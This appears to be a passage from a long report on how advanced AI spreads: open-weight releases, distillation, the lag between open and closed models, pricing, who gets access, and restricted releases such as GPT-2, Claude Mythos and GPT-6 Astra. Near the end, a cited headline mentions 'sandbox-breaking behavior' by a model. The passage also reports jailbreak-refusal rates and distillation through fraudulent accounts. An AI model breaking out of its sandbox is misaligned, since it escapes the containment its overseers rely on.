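If he is right, a paper may be the most useful thing a developer can give its strongest rivals, who already have the computers and staff to act on it. Weights matter more to people who could never train such a model. Cottier estimated that someone running a published model of GPT-3's size could generate 150 million words for about $240 in computing, versus $4,000 through OpenAI's service, but that a strong computer science graduate would need about three months to set this up.

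Records of failure can help too. A developer at Ai2, an American non-profit laboratory, told Linåker and colleagues how useful it had been to read the training logs of two earlier open models. The logs ran to hundreds of pages on "everything that can go wrong during pre-training".

A company that publishes a model's weights loses much of its control over the price. Any cloud business can run the model, so nobody can charge much more than it costs to rent the computers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that customers still need other things, such as search, software tools, reliable computers and someone to hold responsible when the model fails. The company can sell those. But it can no longer enforce its safety rules, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

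Even when a model is available only through hosted access, rivals can copy from it by training their own weaker models on its answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusations are still in dispute.

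Taboga argues that distillation works less well for long tasks. Suppose that at each step a copy has a probability ε of straying from what the original would have done. If the steps are independent, the chance that it strays at least once in T steps is

1 - (1 - ε)^T

If a distilled model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10% over 10 steps and 87% over 200. The original model learned to recover from its own mistakes through trial and error, but the copy learned only from the original's answers. Distillation may therefore produce a model that scores well on tests sooner than one that programs well.

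### How GPT-3 spread

Cottier studied nine language models in detail, including GPT-3. He relied on public sources and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was a text-predicting model that used all its weights for every word and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Seven of the nine met this definition. The other two, including EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly weaker.

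Other developers could get such a model in three main ways:

- **Open publication:** the original developer releases the model or allows someone else to.
- **Replication:** another developer trains a model of the same design from scratch, and its test scores come within 2% of the original's.
- **Incremental research:** another developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a model that is at least as good.

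At first, almost all the spread came from incremental research. Beyond his detailed cases, Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models that developers had built this way before May 2022. They included DeepMind's Gopher, Google's PaLM and the South Korean company Naver's HyperClova. None of these developers made the weights widely available.

In May 2022, two years after GPT-3's announcement, Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful replication. It scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average, and Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied. Open publication then became the main way to get a model like GPT-3, because far more people could download OPT than had ever built such a model. The leading laboratory DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months of GPT-3's announcement, but most researchers had no weights they could use until Meta released OPT.

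The main barrier to catching up was computing power. Cottier estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, while Meta spent about $6 million on OPT. Newer chips explain part of the difference, so waiting made catching up much cheaper. The next biggest barrier was finding engineers who knew how to train such large models.

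Publicity about GPT-3 did the most to help other developers catch up. Google and DeepMind already had the computers and the engineers, but they had not realised how useful such a model would be. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, but it still showed its rivals that the idea worked. Much of the excitement began when people with hosted access showed on Twitter what the model could do.

Second, some developers had sponsored computing. The cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its chips for free, partly to test its own equipment, and French public agencies paid for the computing behind BLOOM, an open model. Third, developers could use open tools. Meta and several others used Megatron-LM, training software from the chip company Nvidia. Nvidia published this code but not the weights of the model it had built with it. This made commercial sense because the code encouraged people to train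 their own models on Nvidia's chips.

Cottier was 85% confident that no university, small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a GPT-3-like model alone in those two years. Those that helped build one had worked with a well-funded company. Computing power was the main obstacle, so this may be another selection effect that reflects who could pay rather than who was better at building AI. Cottier also warned that he was generalising from a few cases in one field, and that many of his estimates could be wrong by a large factor.

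### The reaction to closed models

Cottier saw EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3 as part of a wider reaction to closed models, which led others to release open ones. EleutherAI, Meta and the group behind BLOOM all said they wanted to give researchers access to large models. Their statements alone aren't very convincing, because organisations tend to give flattering reasons for what they do. But Meta also set out to copy GPT-3, which would have made little sense if OpenAI had published the weights.

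He was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, the top three developers at the time, would publish less, and 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best language models. Both forecasts look right. A May 2026 table by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the flagship models of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as available only through hosted access, and has no figures for the computing used to train the latest ones. The forecasts were fairly safe, since Google had already held back PaLM.

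A harder forecast, also at 70%, was that for the five years ending in late 2027, at least one developer would stay within a year of the leaders and deliberately share what it built. At first this looked doubtful. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of one programming test, found that Meta's Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek released R1, an open model that works through problems step by step, only four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of that kind, o1. R1 fell slightly short of o1 on the programming test but roughly matched it in mathematics and science. Several Chinese developers have since stayed well within a year of the leaders.

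Cottier expected frustrated researchers to sustain demand for open models. Commercial rivalry has probably mattered more since then. After R1, American companies released more open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025. Taboga interprets this partly as a response to Chinese competition. If so, open releases can lead to further open releases, just as closed ones did.

### Why a company would give a model away

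The most systematic evidence about companies' motives comes from software. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, examined 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. People from 16 of the projects answered a questionnaire. All considered it important to attract outside contributors, 88% wanted more people to adopt the software, 75% wanted to improve their company's reputation and 63% wanted to influence industry standards. The decision to donate had come from developers rather than managers, according to 38% of respondents.

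A developer may give software away to hurt a rival. In 2022 Meta donated PyTorch, its software for building AI models, to a new foundation whose board included Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. An engineer at another company told Osborne that the move was "made to destroy TensorFlow", Google's competing software. This was an outsider's guess, and nobody from PyTorch answered the questionnaire. Another study that Osborne cites found that after the donation chip makers contributed more to PyTorch, Meta contributed less, and overall activity did not increase.

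Osborne, who also worked as a contractor for the Linux Foundation, warns against assuming that companies release models for the same reasons. Outside programmers can fix shared software, but people who download a model mostly adapt their own copy and move on when a newer one appears. Free labour is therefore probably a weaker motive for publishing a model. Adoption still matters, because engineers who know a company's technology are easier to recruit and may build tools the company can use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said of its Llama models that "the more people who are using it, the more the flywheel will spin".

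A company may also publish a model to make a rival's product cheaper. Taboga compares this to open-source software, where businesses that controlled something scarce gained when the products used with it became cheap. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits if more people can run AI models. It has published the weights of its Nemotron models and some of the training data. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it could afford to give Llama away, while companies that sold access to models had to compete with a free one.

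Meta restricted who could use its Llama models. Llama 2's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, which excluded few businesses other than Meta's largest rivals. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that he could not apply for a Llama licence because he was in mainland China.

Governments' policies can also encourage openness. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) suggests that open models may help Chinese companies compete despite trade restrictions. A company that cannot buy enough advanced chips to serve customers worldwide can let foreign cloud businesses run its model. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company can run the model on their own computers. Such a release would serve the company's interests as well as China's, so it doesn't by itself show that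 the government asked for it.

How open a company should be also depends on whether its customers are likely to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer whose customer builds an app on its AI model. If the developer publishes more, the customer can adapt the model more cheaply and will use it more. But some of the published material makes it easier to switch to a rival's model later, though the customer's growing experience with the first model is a reason to stay.

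Suppose, for illustration, that publishing earns the developer an extra 20 this year and that a customer who stays is worth 100 next year. If publishing raises the chance of losing the customer from 10% to 50%, it costs 40 on average, more than the 20 it earns, so it isn't worthwhile. But if the customer is certain to leave, or certain to stay, whether or not the developer publishes, publishing costs nothing next year.

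Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern. When the customer's experience with the model matters little, the developer publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. When experience matters more, the developer publishes less to keep the customer. When it matters a great deal, the developer can publish more again, and it lowers its fee so that the customer gains experience by using the model more. They also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire, because a developer that no longer expects to keep its customers has less reason to charge a low fee at the start.

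### Similar companies, opposite policies

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, which people could use only through Meta's own apps and programming interface. Meta remained a conventional company controlled by the same founder, so its legal form can't explain the change.

Competition may better explain why Meta published Llama but not Muse Spark. While Llama trailed the leading models, Meta had few sales to lose by publishing it. People might pay for Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, close to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157 and ahead of the best open model in the same table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 152. Meta may also have worried about misuse, since a more capable model is usually more dangerous to release.

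DeepSeek is also a private business, but it has been far more open. It is an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, so it has had less need than most start-ups to earn money from its models. It published R1 under a licence that let almost anyone reuse it, and charged $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek said it had spent only about $5.6 million on computing to train the underlying model, not counting earlier research, though later analyses questioned its cost claims.

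Rich backers can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai, a publicly traded Chinese company, also publishes its leading models. Its revenue was only $105 million in 2025, yet investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. That is more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, so its share price depends almost entirely on what investors expect from it later. Such a company may gain more from publishing an impressive model than from selling access to it.

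The strategy is risky for a company that has little else to sell. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that month, Z.ai's shares fell 35% over two days and MiniMax's fell 17%, while those of Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses outside AI models, fell about 1%. Taboga cautions that other news also moved markets then, but the pattern fits the idea that open models hurt a company most when the model is its only product.

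### A few months behind

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months. The institute tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on specific tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent cyber estimate.

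| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI finds a longer lag in cyber skills than in general ability, while CAISI finds the opposite, so the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which may make some models look closer to the leaders than they are. Still, all of these estimates are far shorter than the two years that researchers waited for an open equivalent of GPT-3.

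A lead of four months gives the first developer little control over who eventually uses the technology. Suppose use has reached 10% of its ceiling on the adoption curve described earlier and is growing at r = 1. It would reach about 13% after four months, compared with 45% after two years. The first developer could choose the earliest customers and charge them a high price, but most users would arrive after an open alternative had appeared.

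Some customers have already switched. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, the share of traffic going to the closed models of four leading American developers fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Use of those models still rose almost fortyfold because total traffic grew so much. These figures, from Taboga, probably overstate the shift in the wider market, since OpenRouter makes it unusually easy to change models.

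People who download a model also need computers that can run it. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year of their release, so people who want to run AI at home wait longer than those who can rent a data centre.

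A four-month lead could matter much more for some uses. A developer might use a very capable model to build the next one before anyone else caught up. A model that finds security holes could give defenders a few months to fix them before attackers had something similar.

The first developer can also extend its lead by keeping its model secret. These estimates generally start from a closed model's release, so they leave out the time between the end of training and release. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months earlier and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months earlier, and he thought both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models. If a laboratory used a transformative system only internally, rivals would have no demonstration to inspire them and no answers to copy. A secretive government project might therefore keep its lead longer than a company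 that has to sell its model to pay for it.

The short lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best models. Meta has already shown how quickly a company's publishing policy can change. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek also kept their strongest models closed, the leading developers would gain much more control over who gets advanced AI, even if their own ownership and policies stayed the same.

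## Who can use AI when companies sell it?

Most people use AI through a company's own app or a feature in software they already have, and few run a downloaded model themselves. How a company makes money therefore affects who can use its models and which version they get.

### Who pays, and who is left out

| Route to users | Who pays | Who is left out or gets less |
|---|---|---|
| Free tier | Investors, and customers on paid plans | Heavy users, who soon reach the limits |
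| Subscription | The user | People who cannot afford the monthly fee |
| Advertising | Advertisers | People whom advertisers will not pay much to reach |
| Business contract | The employer | People without a job, and staff whose employer doesn't buy |
| Bundling with other software | Everyone who buys the software, including those who never use the AI | People who use different software |
| Government agreement | Taxpayers, or the developer at first | People whose government has no agreement |

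OpenAI has offered a free version of ChatGPT since launching it in November 2022, and investors have paid much of the cost. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, relays figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, so customers covered about 38 cents of every dollar OpenAI spent. Much of that spending went on research, so free users did not cause the whole loss. Still, investors played roughly the same role as taxpayers did for the public body in the earlier pricing example, except that investors hope to get their money back.

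The standard paid plans for ChatGPT and Claude each cost $20 a month in the United States. A year's subscription at that price equals about 0.3% of GDP per person in the United States, but about 9% in India. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month, and extended it worldwide the following January. Economic theory predicts that companies will offer cheaper versions like this to people who would not pay the full price.

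Bundling can spread AI quickly because nobody has to sign up for anything new. Google can put its Gemini models into its search engine, its office software and Android phones. Its separate Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by an investment research firm. But with bundling, people can also end up paying for AI they don't want. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its household office subscriptions and raised the price. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot.

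When a business buys AI, the employer decides who gets access. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Many firms buy Claude through an account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic now gets nearly half of its revenue this way, up from 11% in 2023, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic evidently thinks access to the cloud companies' existing customers is worth that fee.

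Governments can provide AI to people who would never have bought it. In 2025 Estonia arranged for secondary-school students to use ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. The companies presumably hope to win larger contracts later. A small, poor country has less to offer in return, so it may struggle to get similar terms.

### Twelve times as many users

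ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, by OpenAI's own count. The number doubled about every eight months until October 2025, when it reached 800 million, then grew by half over the next 11 months. ChatGPT still gained more users per month in the later period, about 36 million compared with 30 million. Steady gains are typical of the middle of an adoption curve, although new features or cheaper plans could still increase the number of people who eventually use it.

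OpenAI's count is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That is about 1 billion people, fewer than OpenAI reported for ChatGPT alone a few months later. Some ChatGPT users fall outside Microsoft's age range, and some people have several accounts. Microsoft may also miss people who rarely use its products. The growth in AI use is too large for any of this to explain, but the exact number of users is quite uncertain.

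The price of a given level of ability has fallen faster than use has risen. Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

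These are prices per token, but customers care about the price of a finished task. Newer models often work through a problem before answering, which uses many more tokens. Suppose an older model costs $20 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens per answer, so each answer costs 2 cents. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 20,000 per answer, so each answer costs 4 cents. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the price per answer has doubled. If the older model is right half the time and the newer one 95% of the time, a correct answer costs about 4 cents on average with either model.

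The gap can be much larger for agents, which may call a model hundreds of times while they read files, run programs and check their own work. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes fears that business customers will rebel against the cost. These customers are often buying work that no model could do two years earlier, so a larger bill doesn't mean worse value. Falling token prices probably help people with simple needs the most. A student can get an explanation of photosynthesis for almost nothing, but a small firm may still find an agent to maintain its software too expensive.

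### Why firms with access may hardly use it

Almost any American business can buy a ChatGPT subscription, but only 22% of firms used AI in July 2026, according to the US Census Bureau. That figure comes from the Bureau's broader question, which covers AI use in any business function, not only in producing goods and services. The survey counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one firm each, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is likely to be higher.

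Larger companies have gone further in adopting AI, but often with few visible results. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of organisations reporting any effect on profits was 37%, no higher than a year earlier. Profits may follow later, competition may pass the gains to customers as lower prices, or many of these projects may not work very well.

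The history of electricity gives a reason to expect a delay. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how slowly American factories gained from electric power. Electric motors supplied only about 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, and took about 20 more years to supply half. Factory owners had arranged their machines around the shafts that carried power from a steam engine. Electric motors were most useful once owners redesigned the building so that each machine could stand wherever the work required. A company that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures may similarly gain little until it changes who does what.

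Employers also influence whether their staff learn to use AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that chatbots were likely to affect. Their paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reports that 83% of workers used chatbots if their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% if their employer did not. These workers could all use much the same products, so differences between developers can't explain the gap. Some of it may be a selection effect, since employers are more likely to encourage chatbots where they suit the work. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker, but an employer's approval probably matters at least as much for an agent that can edit company files.

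Individuals also seem to learn gradually. After six months on ChatGPT, people send about 50% more messages a day and try twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI data in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*.

A lack of trust can hold back adoption even when people have the skills. A hospital or law firm may not want to send confidential records to an outside company, and any business may hesitate to depend on one supplier. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* cites a poll of 500 American executives in which 47% said their business would stop working properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service. Zapier, which commissioned the poll, sells software that connects businesses to many suppliers, so it has a commercial interest in the result. A non-profit developer might win customers' trust more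 easily, as the theory of contract failure suggests, but it would be no better placed than a company to retrain their staff or redesign their procedures.

### Which countries are catching up?

OpenAI presents ChatGPT as spreading quickly to poorer countries. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports growth in every region, with the fastest relative growth since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries with low scores on the UN's index of income, health and education. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. El Observador's *Uruguay es uno de los tres países del mundo donde más aumentó* reports that countries with low use per person were catching up with early adopters in the second quarter of 2026. In the previous quarter, the Dominican Republic had risen from 53rd to 44th in messages per person, according to El Cronista's *El uso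 de ChatGPT se dispara en México*.

Microsoft, by contrast, found that the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026. But in relative terms, use grew slightly faster in the Global South (5.2%) than in the Global North (4.7%). Microsoft's widening gap and OpenAI's rapid growth in poorer countries can both be real, because a country that starts with few users can grow faster for years while falling further behind in the share of people who use AI.

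People in richer countries tend to use Claude more. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found in September 2025 that a country with 1% higher income per person tended to have 0.7% higher use per person. At that rate, people in a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much. Israel's use per working-age person was seven times the world average, while Nigeria's was a fifth of the average.

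Income doesn't explain all the differences in how people use AI. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) compares more than 70 countries where people use ChatGPT heavily, and finds that some use three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others. Individuals differ even more, and a typical power user uses about seven times as much as a typical user. The head of the team that sells OpenAI's partnerships to governments wrote the article, so he had a commercial reason to stress the gap. Still, user counts like Microsoft's would miss such differences.

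People may also get worse service in some languages. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT often searches the web in English even when the user asks in another language. An Arabic speaker may therefore get an answer in Arabic that draws on English sources and misses better local ones.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies mostly owned by firms from such countries, wherever those companies operate. Chinese companies serve the Chinese market, so most people there can still use a capable model. People in Iran or North Korea have fewer alternatives. Sanctions, censorship and security fears account for much of this exclusion, and a non-profit or public developer in the United States would face many of the same laws.

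### What people use it for

The answer depends heavily on which company's users one studies. In a 2025 paper, researchers at OpenAI and Harvard classified only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as computer programming. The same month, Anthropic classified 36% of Claude conversations as computing and mathematical tasks. The two categories aren't identical, but that can't explain such a large difference. Someone who saw only Claude's data might conclude that AI is mainly a tool for programmers.

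People use ChatGPT's individual plans mostly for private purposes. Work accounted for 32.2% of messages in September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*. In the 2025 paper, work's share of messages was 57% among people in computer-related jobs and 40% among those in non-professional jobs, so the benefits at work may have gone disproportionately to people who were already well paid.

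Work use is also becoming more varied. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages into 165 activities, such as preparing teaching materials or analysing business data. In the 74 countries with complete data, the ten most common activities fell from an average of 56.0% of work messages in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Men made up most of ChatGPT's early users, but people with typically feminine names now outnumber those with typically masculine ones. The share of messages from people over 35 has risen slightly.

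All of these figures come from companies that sell AI and choose what to publish. OpenAI's figures exclude its business and education products and Codex, its programming agent, so they probably understate how much of ChatGPT's use is for work. Small changes in method can also affect the results. The 2025 paper found that 24% of messages were requests for information by the middle of that year, but the figure for June 2025 is 18.3% in OpenAI's newer data. Both used the same instructions to classify messages, and OpenAI has not explained the difference.

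### Adverts or large customers

In early 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest paid plan. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep adverts out of Claude. Sam Altman replied that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", and said OpenAI also wanted to reach billions of people who couldn't pay for a subscription. Claude has a free version too, but Altman had a point that Anthropic's money comes from customers who can pay.

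Anthropic earns far more from a large business than from an individual. In the year to September 2026, 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra's summary of the amended registration statement. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. That averages roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one. The large customers include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025 were in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

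Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10%. In 2025, two customers accounted for 12% each. Anthropic seems to be growing less dependent on its largest customers, since the top five's share fell from an implied figure of about 29% in the first half of 2026 to 21% in the third quarter.

Many people may benefit despite such concentration. Anthropic has not named the five customers (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). If one of them makes a popular programming tool, hundreds of thousands of people might use Claude through it, but the tool's maker would decide what they pay and which model they get.

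When computing power is scarce, a company that earns $2.2 million from one customer and $230 from another has an obvious reason to serve the first one better. Large customers can also leave easily. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many can cut back or stop at short notice. Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, so it can't ignore its largest buyers. It also has a reason to look for new customers of every size to help cover those bills. Its subscription revenue rose from $789 million in all of 2025 to $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

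Advertising changes which users are worth having. A person who will never pay for a subscription can still earn OpenAI money, which makes a generous free tier easier to sustain. However, advertisers pay far more to reach people with money to spend. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada, but less than $6 in Asia and the Pacific. If ChatGPT's adverts follow the same pattern, they could pay for good free service in rich countries and leave users elsewhere dependent on investors' patience. (A later section discusses the harm that advertising may do to the users themselves.)

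### Business model or legal form?

Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the business model predicts who gets access much better than the legal form does. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but OpenAI has built a mass-market product while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Google belongs to a conventional company, but its Gemini app reaches people on a scale similar to ChatGPT's. Like ChatGPT, Gemini has a free version, and Google's huge advertising business supports it.

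OpenAI's own history supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. It launched ChatGPT as a free product while a non-profit controlled the company, and it kept the free version after restructuring in October 2025. It had been spending more than twice its revenue, so it had good reason to want advertising income under either structure. The arrival of adverts a few months after the restructuring is therefore weak evidence that the new structure made OpenAI more commercial.

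Recent price cuts also look more like a result of competition than of legal form. OpenAI has lowered prices for its cheaper models and told investors that this increased usage, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Anthropic estimates that its own price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. During those months, the two companies were competing with each other and with cheap open models from China, and neither changed its legal form.

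One weakness of this comparison is that legal form can affect the business model. OpenAI could give ChatGPT away at a loss because investors expected future profits, whereas a pure non-profit would have needed donors willing to spend billions of dollars a year. It is also almost obvious that a company with a good free product reaches more people than one without.

The legal form might matter more if the founding documents included wide access as a goal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could pursue that purpose faithfully while serving only a few thousand businesses. If a public benefit corporation's stated purpose were cheap AI for everyone, its directors would at least have a legal reason to accept lower profits from poorer users.

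The founders' beliefs may have mattered more than either corporate form or business model. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. If Anthropic had released Claude first, it, rather than OpenAI, might now have a billion users and sell adverts.

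## Who gets access when a developer judges a model too dangerous for everyone?

In 2022, Anthropic held back Claude from the whole public. A developer can instead make a restricted release, giving a model, or some of its capabilities, only to users it selects. The developer then decides who benefits first, and everyone else has to judge its reasons from the outside.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), OpenAI first published a version 8% as large as the full model and released four sizes in all over nine months.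 MIT Technology Review reported that selected research institutions studied the full model in the meantime.

*How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that by August, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. OpenAI's partners confirmed, however, that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles. The precautions may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous. The full release in November led to no obvious wave of abuse, which suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the danger.

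When OpenAI withheld its full language model, some researchers accused it of seeking publicity and making its results harder to check. Others pointed out that Photoshop already let people create fakes. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that faking was easier than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

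The delay could not have lasted long, because five other groups had replicated the full model by August. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI aimed to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. A leak can also cut that time short. In 2022 Stability AI first offered only hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

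### One model under two names

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, a skill that helps both people who fix flaws and people who exploit them.

Anthropic chose the first users itself. Its *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and set prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

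On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after working with its partners and the US government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' software could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

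That month Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a public version, Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block risky work in cybersecurity and biology. But on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

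In October, Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through three tiers of its verification scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks and checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
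| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

By November, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 at the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, a different Claude model answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

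### Astra's first testers

OpenAI sold its most capable model to ordinary customers from the start but withheld some of its abilities. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and other safeguards had to cover the rest.

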